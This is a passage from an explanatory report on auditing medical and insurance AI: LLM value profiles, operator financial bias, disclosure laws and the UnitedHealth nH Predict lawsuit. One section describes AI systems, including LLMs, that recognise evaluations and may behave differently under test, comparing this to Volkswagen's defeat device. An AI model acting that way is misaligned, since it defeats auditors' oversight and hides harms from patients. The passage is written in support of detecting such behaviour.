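| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

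To decide whether an LLM was unusual, the researchers measured how far each physician's profile was from the pooled profile of the other physicians. The last four LLMs in the table were further from the physicians' profile than 95% of individual physicians. The other eight were within the physician range, but they also gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did. Individual physicians' shares for autonomy ranged from 16.7% to 81.3%, and six of the 12 LLMs were below 16.7%.

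The four principles have no official ranking, so an unusual profile isn't necessarily wrong. The physicians were also unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and other doctors or patients might choose differently. But an LLM's priorities could affect spending even if nobody designed it to make money. Chandak and colleagues cite research finding that physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment explain more of the regional variation in US health spending than financial incentives do.

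Profiles can change between versions of an LLM. In July 2026 the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share for autonomy was 12.0%, about twice that of GPT-5.2 and just inside the physician range. The two models' usual recommendations differed in six of the 50 cases. OpenAI partly funded the research, but there is little sign that the funding helped the company, since GPT-5.2 was the LLM furthest from the physicians.

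### How far to trust the weights

Rewording the cases changed few answers. The researchers rewrote the phrases that express values, replacing between 20% and 100% of the words, and gave the new versions to three LLMs. The answers differed from the LLM's usual choice in fewer than 9% of trials, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same. When the researchers reversed the meaning, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, the figure rose to 23%. The LLMs responded more to meaning than to wording, but they still kept their usual answer in about three-quarters of trials after the reversal. Answers may be less stable in other medical tasks, such as Gourabathina and colleagues' triage tests, where superficial changes often led to more errors.

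The LLMs recommended one of the two options in about 99% of responses even when the researchers did not tell them to choose, so that instruction alone does not explain their consistency.

The tags are the least reliable part of this method. Eight physicians who had helped build the test tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and any two of them agreed only 59% of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a principle at all, not whether it promoted or violated the principle. When the researchers recalculated the profiles with the new tags, the highest-ranked principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 LLMs, and the full ranking stayed the same for only two.

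The new tags differed from the old in only 38 of 400 places, because the researchers kept the original tag in the 142 places where the physicians had no majority view. An independent set of tags might therefore have changed the rankings even more. The comparison with physicians was more stable. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large remained closest to them, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro furthest. This makes sense, because a wrong tag distorts the physicians' profile as well as the LLM's. An auditor can be fairly confident that GPT-5.2's choices differed from the physicians', but less confident that beneficence was the reason.

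The statistics also make the LLMs' priorities look more certain than they are. A test for unequal weights was positive for 10 of the 12 LLMs but only 11 of the 25 physicians. The test counted an LLM's ten answers to a case as ten pieces of evidence, though they were nearly identical, while each physician answered once. This probably explains some of the gap between LLMs and physicians.

Each physician's profile depends on only 50 answers, so chance makes the physicians look more varied than they are and widens their range. Another statistical model, which reduces this noise, put the same four LLMs outside the range with a probability of more than 97%, and another four with a probability of at least 88%. This model may make the physicians look too similar, so the true number of outliers could be between four and eight.

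Even accurate weights would leave much of each decision unexplained. The regression predicts that GPT-5.2 would hold the psychiatric patient 68% of the time, but an LLM that consistent would probably choose the same option nearly every time it saw this case. The 68% is better understood as an average over many cases with the same tags.

### Adding the operator's money

An auditor can estimate λ in the same way, by including the operator's financial gain in the regression. For a choice between operating now and waiting, the regression is

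logit p = a + w_H × H + w_M × M

where p is the probability of recommending surgery, H is the number of extra months of good health that surgery offers, and M is the hospital's extra gain from operating, in thousands of dollars. The constant a covers any general leaning for or against surgery. This is the original decision rule with some randomness added, so

λ = w_M / w_H

Researchers have used regressions like this to measure LLMs' trade-offs. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses the ratio of two weights to show how an LLM balances two outcomes when choosing how to run a simulated emergency department. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates an LLM's willingness to pay from 240 choices between two options. In *What do LLMs value?* (2026), Chandak, Healey and colleagues had five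 LLMs compare pairs of simulated blood glucose records to see how the models judged diabetes control. None of these studies looked for an operator's financial interest.

In an example with invented numbers, an auditor writes 400 different cases, 100 for each cell of the table, and records how often the system recommends surgery.

| | Hospital gains $1,000 | Hospital gains $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery adds 1 month of health | 31% | 50% |
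| Surgery adds 3 months of health | 50% | 69% |

The log-odds of 31%, 50% and 69% are −0.8, 0 and 0.8. An extra $4,000 raises the log-odds by 0.8, so w_M is 0.2 per $1,000. Two extra months of health also raise them by 0.8, so w_H is 0.4 per month. λ is therefore 0.2 / 0.4, or half a month of health per $1,000. In the two cells with 50%, an extra $4,000 for the hospital makes up for two fewer months of benefit to the patient, which is the same trade-off.

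The 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from about 0.15 to 0.85. With only 50 cases, the number in VALUEPRISM, it would run from about −0.5 to 1.5, and the auditor couldn't tell whether money mattered.

Money and benefit have to vary independently across the cases. Suppose the auditor had only the top-left and bottom-right cells, because the operations that help patients most also pay the hospital most. Recommendations for surgery would rise from 31% to 69%, but the auditor could not tell whether money or benefit caused the rise. A system that gave no weight to money and had a w_H of 0.8 would produce exactly these figures, and so would one that gave no weight to health and had a w_M of 0.4. More cases of the same two kinds would not help. If money and benefit had a correlation of 0.9, the auditor would need about five times as many cases to estimate the weights as well as if they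 were uncorrelated. This is a serious problem with real medical records. An auditor who writes the cases can avoid it by assigning the money at random, as Gillani and Baig did with their invented doctors' fees.

Adding money to VALUEPRISM would be less informative. Its tags show that an option helps the patient but not by how much, so the regression could detect an effect of money but not express it in months of health. Because the regression has no constant, a general leaning towards intensive treatment would look like a response to money if the more intensive treatment always paid more. The auditor should also not convert the money weight into a percentage share, because the formula gives every factor a positive share. If the four principles each had a weight of 0.4 and money had a weight of zero, money would still get a share of about 5%.

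A good regression should also include a term for which option came first, as in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making*, and a term for whether the hospital gains anything at all. A regression with only the dollar amount could miss a preference like the one in Wu and colleagues' flight tests, which hardly depended on the size of the commission.

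LLMs may also react to a large number without using it correctly. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four LLMs to classify 768 women as being at high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts stated how much worse it was to miss a case than to raise a false alarm, or the reverse. An LLM should flag anyone with a risk above 33% if missing a case is twice as bad, and anyone above about 5% if it is 20 times as bad. The researchers tried three wordings with each LLM, and the LLMs responded correctly to both which error was worse and by how much in only 2 of the 12 combinations. More often, a larger number shifted the answers in the same direction regardless of which error was worse.

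These were older, openly downloadable LLMs, and newer ones may do better. Still, an auditor should include cases in which the hospital gains $5,000 by operating and cases in which it loses $5,000. If both make the system recommend surgery more often, it is reacting to the number itself, and a positive w_M estimated from the gain cases alone would be misleading.

### Quality of life against length of life

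The same approach can detect a survival target if the auditor replaces money with months of survival and includes quality of life as a separate factor. The right balance between the two depends on what the patient wants. A treatment that adds four months, mostly in hospital, may suit a patient who hopes to see a grandchild born but not one who wants to die at home.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether LLMs adjust their advice to a patient's stated wishes. The two cases were drawn from the records of Medicaid patients, one with cancer and one with chest discomfort. Basu added either a statement from the patient, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or a note that the patient had stated no preference. Four LLMs then each recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

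Without a stated patient preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 on the scale of treatment aggressiveness, DeepSeek-R1's averaged 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Pro's both averaged 2.0. Patients who put length of life first got more aggressive recommendations, and those who put quality of life first got less aggressive ones. Statements of these priorities moved the rating by 1.1 points on average, compared with about 0.4 points for statements about how much control the patient wanted over the decision.

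Across all the preferences, the average shift ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini to 1.1 for DeepSeek. The shifts were in the expected direction 62.5% of the time for Gemini, 75% for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and 100% for DeepSeek. Yet all four LLMs produced a statement every time that they had taken the patient's wishes into account. Such a statement is therefore weak evidence of how much the patient's wishes changed an LLM's advice.

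Basu describes the shifts as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but seems to have divided by the scale's four-point range twice. Dividing once gives 13% to 27%. Even these percentages are too low for some LLMs, because one that starts at 2 can become only one point less aggressive.

The right size for the shifts is also unclear. Someone with chest discomfort may need urgent tests whatever they think about quality of life, so a small shift could be medically appropriate. The LLMs rated their own recommendations, the study had only two cases, and each LLM saw each version once. Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better. The best two raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four to five out of eight, which could easily be chance.

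A panel of physicians could supply the missing standard by judging the same cases with the same statements. In another invented example, physicians recommend the four-month treatment to 80% of patients who put length of life first and 30% of those who put quality first. A system that recommends it to 80% and 75% of these groups gives survival much more weight than the physicians do, but the difference shows only in the second group.

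### "Values In the Model" labels

If LLMs have measurable priorities, developers or hospitals could publish them. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal by Goldberg and colleagues in NEJM AI to give medical AI "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels on food. Isaac Kohane, who also worked on VALUEPRISM, led the paper, according to the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

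The proposal gives the example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that is paid for each service recommends an MRI scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and perhaps physiotherapy. Both answers are defensible. A label would state whether the developer deliberately tuned the system to recommend more treatment or to save money. It would also report how the system behaved on a large set of test cases and compare its choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and other groups.

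The test results would be more useful than the developer's statement, since a developer might not know about a bias or might not want to admit it. But the tagging in VALUEPRISM suggests that a label shouldn't rank abstract values, because "puts beneficence first" could become "puts justice first" if different physicians tagged the cases. A label could instead report the system's choices, which readers could check without agreeing on what justice means. For example, it could show that the system recommended surgery in 70% of borderline back cases, compared with 45% for a panel of physicians.

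A label would also go out of date with each new version, and one overall score could hide differences between specialties. In Basu's small study, GPT-5.2's aggressiveness was 4.0 for the heart patient and 3.0 for the cancer patient. A hospital or insurer can add its own instructions, like those that changed GPT-4's advice about growth hormone. The original LLM's label might then not describe the product a patient encounters, so the tester would have to examine the finished product. The proposal also calls for new test cases from time to time, because any widely used set is likely to end up in developers' training data.

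### A hospital chatbot that favoured tests over drugs

Yuyu Chen and colleagues ran the field experiment in *Directional AI Advice* at a large public hospital in Sichuan province, China, in June 2025. When patients booked appointments online with participating physicians, the researchers randomly gave half of them a link to a chatbot they could consult before the visit. The comparison covers 11,666 completed visits.

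The chatbot was much more cautious about drugs than about tests. It recommended diagnostic tests without any caution in 94.5% of its discussions of them, but attached warnings to 69.7% of its mentions of general medicines, 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot discussed them in 58.2% of its replies.

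Offering patients the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between patients and physicians. It raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from a typical rate of 23%. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. If the offer affected only those who used it, it lowered their prescription rate by about 27 points and raised their testing rate by about 16. Total spending did not change significantly.

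The researchers assigned access at random, so the chatbot very probably caused these changes. It is less clear whether the slant of its advice caused them, because patients who have organised their thoughts before a nine-minute appointment might ask for fewer drugs whatever the chatbot recommends. Comparing this chatbot with a more neutral one would separate the two effects. The changes were concentrated among physicians who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, which fits either explanation.

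The researchers attribute the slant to developers' fear of legal liability. A company could face a lawsuit if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, but patients and insurers pay for an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models give this explanation some direct support. In them, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as an aim and told the models to provide medical information without definitive advice. The researchers also gave patients' opening messages to six other LLMs. Each model recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time, but recommended medicines without caution only 10% to 56% of the time.

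As the researchers argue, this variation suggests that developers' choices affect how cautious an LLM is, but those choices needn't be about liability. A developer that cared only about patients' safety would also want its LLM to warn them against taking antibiotics without seeing a doctor. Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong, and in such cases a test is often a sensible step before a drug. LLMs may also have learned the pattern from drug leaflets, which are full of warnings. Part of the gap exists because the researchers counted any mention of a side effect as a caution, and most drugs have more side effects than a blood test does.

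The hospital's finances might also explain this pattern. Chinese public hospitals earn much of their income from the services they provide but may not add a markup to the price of drugs, so a chatbot that steers patients from drugs to tests could benefit the hospital financially. However, the six other LLMs showed the same pattern without any connection to the hospital, which makes this explanation less likely.

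The replies alone can't settle which explanation is right, because drugs carry more medical risk than most tests and probably more legal risk for the developer too. An auditor has the same problem estimating λ when money and benefit rise together. Separating the explanations requires cases in which medical and legal risk differ. An auditor could ask about tests that can themselves cause harm, such as a biopsy or a scan that requires an injected dye. An LLM that follows medical risk should warn about these roughly as often as it warns about drugs of similar danger. An auditor could also compare an LLM's answers before and after a change in developers' legal liability, while the medical evidence stays the same. The developer's internal instructions and training records would be more direct evidence of its motive.

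## What outside auditors are allowed to see

Few outsiders can run all the tests described so far, because the tests require different kinds of access. A researcher with millions of Medicare claims can't submit an invented patient to an insurer's software. Anyone can submit invented patients to a public chatbot, but only the company that runs it can see the chatbot's answers to real patients.

| Access | What an auditor can do with it | Who usually has it |
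|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Compare insurers, places and years | Anyone |
| Individual decision records | Run outcome tests and blinded re-reviews, check whether stays end on the forecast date | Regulators, courts and some researchers |
| Freedom to submit test cases | Run paired tests, measure the noise floor, estimate λ | Anyone for a public chatbot, otherwise the operator and people it permits |
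| Internal documents | Learn about goals, expected savings and staff targets | Courts, legislators and regulators |
| The model itself | Read its rules, retrain it, search for rare faults | Usually only the developer |

An output-only audit can use the first three. In insurance, submitting test cases usually requires the consent of the insurer or a regulator, since requesting treatment for a patient who doesn't exist could count as fraud.

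### What insurers have to publish

A 2024 federal rule makes many US insurers post prior-authorisation figures on their websites every year. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the plans on HealthCare.gov, but not employers' plans. The first figures, for 2025, were due by 31 March 2026. According to KFF, insurers must give approval rates, denial rates and response times for all medical services combined, excluding prescription drugs. They must also report how often appeals succeed.

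The figures leave out most of what an auditor would want. Insurers don't have to break them down by service or give reasons for refusing, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates*. They also don't have to say whether software took part in a decision. This matters because many insurers use it. In a survey of 93 insurers described in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), 68% of those selling major medical policies to individuals were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorisations, and 12% to deny them.

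The first releases were hard to find and use. Artificer Health's *CMS-0057-F Compliance Scorecard* (2026) describes an automated search that found no sign of the required figures for 1,154 of 1,276 insurers and public programmes. The search may have missed some pages, so the true number is probably lower. Medicare Advantage companies list the figures they do post by contract number, which few members know, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *New Public Data on Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization* (2026).

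One such report, Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*, shows that the insurer approved 40,522 of 42,983 non-urgent requests, or 94%. The count combines first requests with reviews of care already under way, so a reader can't separate refusals to start treatment from decisions to stop paying for it, the kind of decision the Lokken family is suing over.

KFF compiled figures for 14 large insurers with about 71 million members. The insurers refused 14% of standard requests in Medicaid and 18% in HealthCare.gov plans, compared with 12% in Medicare Advantage, MedCity News reports. The highest rates were 23% at Independence Health Group in Medicaid and 25% at Centene in HealthCare.gov plans, according to Healthcare Dive. These differences can help a regulator decide where to look first, but they also depend on how much care needs the insurer's approval.

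An overall figure can also hide a severe policy towards one kind of care, as UnitedHealthcare's published denial rate did. According to KFF, Medicare is running a pilot that collects figures for each plan and service, and it expects to extend this to all plans in 2027. That would let outsiders spot such a policy without a Senate investigation. They still couldn't tell whether software caused it unless insurers also had to name the tools they used, as Mello and colleagues recommend.

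### State inspection laws

The Kansas researchers describe laws in three states that let officials inspect insurers' AI tools. Texas bans insurers from using AI to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and its insurance commissioner can inspect any AI tools they use for other work. Maryland requires tools that help review requests for care to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and state officials can inspect and audit them. California has had a similar inspection power since January 2025, and only a licensed clinician there can make the final decision that care is medically unnecessary.

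These powers belong to regulators. A patient or university researcher learns something only if the regulator investigates and publishes the result. An inspector would also need clinicians' review times, because the software alone wouldn't show whether the clinician who made the "final" decision spent 20 minutes on it or 1.2 seconds.

The federal government has challenged the states' role in regulating AI. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which Respan (2026) describes as asserting federal authority over AI regulation. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the federal government can sue a state or withhold some funding. In *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, Levy (2026) reported in June that Congress had stalled and that states were passing more AI laws despite the president's warning.

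Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, states are the main regulators of insurance, and a federal law overrides state insurance law only if it specifically concerns insurance. State legislators relied on the Act in NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026). A general federal law on AI might therefore leave the Texas, Maryland and California laws in force, unless Congress wrote insurance into it.

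Older federal laws already limit these state powers more than the executive order does. States can't directly regulate the health plans that large employers fund themselves. They also have little authority over how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions, which is why the judge dismissed several of the legal claims in the Lokken case. The Texas ban would probably not apply, then, when a Medicare Advantage insurer uses a tool like nH Predict. Medicare has its own rule, in force since January 2024, which allows AI but requires plans to base each decision on the individual patient and have a clinician review medical necessity. Mello and colleagues point out that the federal rules don't require plans to have a process for making sure this happens.

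### The insurance commissioners' questionnaire

State regulators have been developing a common set of questions about AI through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). They call it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool). Twelve states, including California and Maryland but not Texas, began testing it in March 2026. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire, according to minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

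The insurance regulators' questionnaire on AI has four parts. In the first, a company lists its models, separating those that directly affect customers from those that matter to its finances. The other three cover how the company governs its AI, the purpose, development and limits of particular models, and the models' data. After the pilot, regulators added questions on explaining decisions and on overseeing models bought from other companies, according to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*.

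Life insurers wanted a definition that excluded algorithms that don't make decisions on their own. The regulators refused because such algorithms can still influence the people who make the decisions, according to NAIC (2026). The narrower definition could have left out nH Predict, the best-known disputed tool in health insurance, because UnitedHealth describes it as a guide for staff.

One weakness in the first part of the questionnaire is that a regulator can let the company choose how important a model must be before it has to appear in the inventory, as long as the company discloses the threshold. The larger limitation is that regulators mostly ask companies about their systems instead of testing them. An insurer could describe its testing and oversight truthfully and still have a tool that favours cheap decisions, if it never tested for that. Nearly a third of health insurers in an NAIC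 survey didn't regularly test their models for bias, according to Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*.

The public is also unlikely to see the answers, because the states rely on their examination powers to keep them confidential, as Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* explains. The pilot was due to finish in September. Regulators then revised the questions and held public meetings on them in October and November. They planned to consider the final version for adoption at their autumn conference, where the NAIC working group's session was on 16 November 2026.

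### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, software that decides who is eligible for public healthcare, and emergency triage systems. Medical devices that contain AI are usually high-risk too if they need an independent safety assessment. A private insurer's tool for refusing claims is not clearly on the list, so these duties might not apply to a tool like nH Predict if it were used in Europe.

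The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to document how the systems work, manage the quality of their data and build in automatic logs. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for medical devices, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Commission has separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where most of the duties wouldn't apply directly.

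The logs may matter most to an auditor because they record individual decisions. Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months. That's long enough to sample recent decisions, but a test based on one-year survival would need someone to copy the logs before the organisation deleted them.

The act also lets national authorities see a system's documentation and training data, but they can demand its source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. It gives academics and patients no right to see any of this material.

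### What the court ordered in the Lokken case

A lawsuit can uncover documents that published figures and questionnaires would not. On 9 March 2026, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over most of the categories of documents the plaintiffs had requested. These include documents on nH Predict's goals and expected benefits, and on whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to produce its projected savings on post-hospital care, and records of the performance reviews, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend that care.

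The order covers some of these records from as early as 2017, two years before UnitedHealth says it began using the program. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected the company's argument that the earlier documents were irrelevant, because the plaintiffs need them to see what changed when the company started using the program. UnitedHealth must also identify the members of its internal AI review board and the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients. It had objected that identifying everyone involved would mean naming thousands of people.

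The court refused to make UnitedHealth produce nH Predict's data, rules and source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to a breach-of-contract claim. The plaintiffs therefore can't run the program on altered patient records, or check whether the six million earlier stays in its database were too short.

Documents can help establish motive, which is rarely clear from decisions alone. Suppose nH Predict's forecasts were three days too short on average. The company might have wanted short forecasts, or its developers might have trained the program on patients whose insurers had already cut their stays. The discharge dates would look the same either way. An email showing that managers learned of the error and kept using the forecasts as targets would distinguish between the two explanations.

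A projection of savings is weaker evidence of bad faith than it may appear, because insurers buy most software to save money and some patients really are better off at home. UnitedHealth argued that its "normal business activities of profit maximization" can't show bad faith. The projection's value as evidence depends on where the company expected the savings to come from. A plan to spend less on paperwork would support its account, while a plan that assumed stays shorter than doctors recommended would support the plaintiffs'. Records of staff pay could reveal even more, because they would show whether employees lost money by departing from the forecast.

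A lack of incriminating documents wouldn't clear UnitedHealth. Practice Fusion's staff kept their sales estimates for the opioid alert out of the written proposal, and other companies can be just as careful. The public may also see little of what UnitedHealth produces in discovery, because that material is not publicly available, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Outsiders will mostly have to wait for court filings or a trial.

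### Systems that recognise a test

Test cases are useful only if the system treats them like real ones. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers. The software used such signs to detect the test and turn on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

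Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy a year earlier by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The researchers showed that something was wrong without the source code, but it took further investigation to establish that Volkswagen had done it deliberately.

An insurer or hospital could do something similar by giving auditors' accounts a more generous version of its software. It could also happen with less planning. Developers who know which cases an auditor uses may tune their systems until they pass, and the improvement may not extend to other patients. An LLM might also detect that a case is a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models could tell tests from real use much better than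 chance, though not as well as people could. Auditors therefore can't assume that a model will treat test cases like real ones, although it may do so even when it detects a test.

The auditor can check whether the system treats audits differently by sending the same cases through two channels, one the operator knows about and one that looks like ordinary use. If the system refuses 9% of 1,000 requests in the first channel and 13% of the same requests in the second, and the gap exceeds the noise floor, it is treating the audit differently. Insurers would have to agree to the second channel in advance without knowing when the auditor would use it.

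If auditors randomly sample real decisions after the system has made them, neither the software nor its operator can know in advance which patients to treat well for the audit. Godinot and colleagues (2024), in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?*, proved a related result for operators who change the answers they give auditors. If the operator's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions beats random sampling for estimating properties such as a gap in approval rates between groups.

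Random sampling works only if the auditor draws from a complete list. An insurer that chose the files itself could leave out the worst ones. The auditor can check the list against denial letters collected from patients. If the insurer had left out 5% of its denials at random, checking 60 letters would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing denial. A random sample also can't replace paired tests, because no two real patients differ only in what the hospital earns from them.

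### Privacy, updates and too few auditors

Removing private information from medical records can also remove the evidence auditors need. One standard US method of anonymizing records deletes every date more precise than the year, including admission and discharge dates. Auditors could then not check whether nursing-home stays end on the day nH Predict forecasts. Giving the forecast and actual stay in days would preserve this test without revealing calendar dates. For other tests, researchers can work inside a secure system and take away only totals, or sign an agreement that lets them use more detailed records.

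Software can also change before an audit is finished. Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best told the NAIC working group that a supplier's update can alter how an insurer's system behaves even if the insurer changes nothing. Insurers often struggle to get the right to test a supplier's model or to hear about important changes. The instructions, tools and computing time given to a model can matter as much as the model itself, so approving one version of an LLM doesn't mean approving every product that uses it.

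Frequent software updates make a sample less informative about each version. Suppose an auditor reads 480 refusals from one year, which is enough to estimate an error rate of 13% to within about 3 percentage points. If the insurer updated its software every month, each version would have only 40 refusals and a margin of about 10 points. Every decision record should therefore identify the software version that made the decision. The auditor can also run a fixed set of private test cases after each update and read more real files only when the answers change.

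Auditors may not have time for even this. Mello and colleagues mention a large insurer with 1,000 uses of AI, which they think makes meaningful oversight unrealistic. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulated an overloaded auditor. LLMs allocated hospital beds after a disaster to pairs of patients who differed only in a feature such as nationality, and another LLM checked the decisions. With unlimited time, the auditor reviewed all 38 biased decisions and caught 31. When it could review only one case per turn, it reviewed 21 of 32 biased decisions and caught 18. It caught a similar share of the biased decisions it reviewed in both conditions, but the limit left about a third of the biased decisions unreviewed.

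Putting the riskiest decisions first raised the share of biased decisions that the auditor reviewed from 66% to 92%. The simulation used one fairly weak LLM, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Its definition of risk would also work poorly for finding financial bias. The auditor prioritized denials and decisions whose explanations mentioned a protected characteristic, but explanations from an insurer's software are unlikely to mention the insurer's profit.

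An auditor who reads only suspicious cases also cannot estimate the overall error rate. An auditor with time for 600 files could read 480 chosen at random and use the other 120 to follow up warning signs, such as refusals that a doctor signed within seconds.

### Is it enough to see the decisions?

Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send questions and read answers will miss unusual failures, struggle to find which part of a system caused a problem, and have to rely on unreliable explanations. Auditors with access to a model's internal calculations can search much more efficiently for inputs that make it fail. They can also retrain it to bring out behaviour that ordinary questions don't reveal. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, training data and the developer's test results.

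The argument for letting auditors look inside a system is strongest for rare faults. If a hidden rule affected one decision in 10,000, a random sample of 480 would have only about a 5% chance of including an example. Someone reading the system's code could find the rule immediately. This is less true of an LLM, since nobody can read its priorities from billions of numbers the way a programmer reads a rule.

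In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur (2024) argue instead that auditors should always be able to send questions to a system, because this is a reasonable compromise between trade secrets, privacy and the need for efficient, standard audits. Any further access should depend on what the auditors are trying to prove. The EU's rule on source code follows a similar principle.

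An auditor can probably detect a financial bias from a model's decisions alone. A bias large enough to save an insurer substantial money has to affect many decisions or very expensive ones, so sampling those will usually reveal it. The bias may also come from outside the model. Managers reportedly gave instructions to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of nH Predict's forecast, and reading the source code would not have revealed this. For detecting financial bias, Casper and colleagues' case for access to documents is therefore more persuasive than their case for access to the model's internal calculations.

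Insurers have several arguments for secrecy. Their software may have cost a lot to build, and competitors could copy it. If doctors knew which words triggered an approval, some would use them whether or not they described the patient. Insurers and their suppliers also worry about patients' privacy and the cost of answering regulators. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticised the pilot before it began.

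The concern that doctors would game the system if they knew its rules is reasonable for fraud detection, where publishing the warning signs would help criminals avoid them. It is weaker for medical necessity, because patients and doctors need to know what the insurer considers necessary, and Medicare Advantage plans already have to publish the coverage criteria they write themselves. To keep the model from being copied, Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work in secure facilities or through an interface that doesn't give them the model.

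Most of these arguments concern the software's design, so they give an insurer little reason to refuse a blinded review of random decisions. Test cases carry slightly more risk, because a competitor that saw enough of the software's answers could reconstruct a simple scoring formula. A regulator could prevent that by keeping the answers confidential and publishing only the audit's results.
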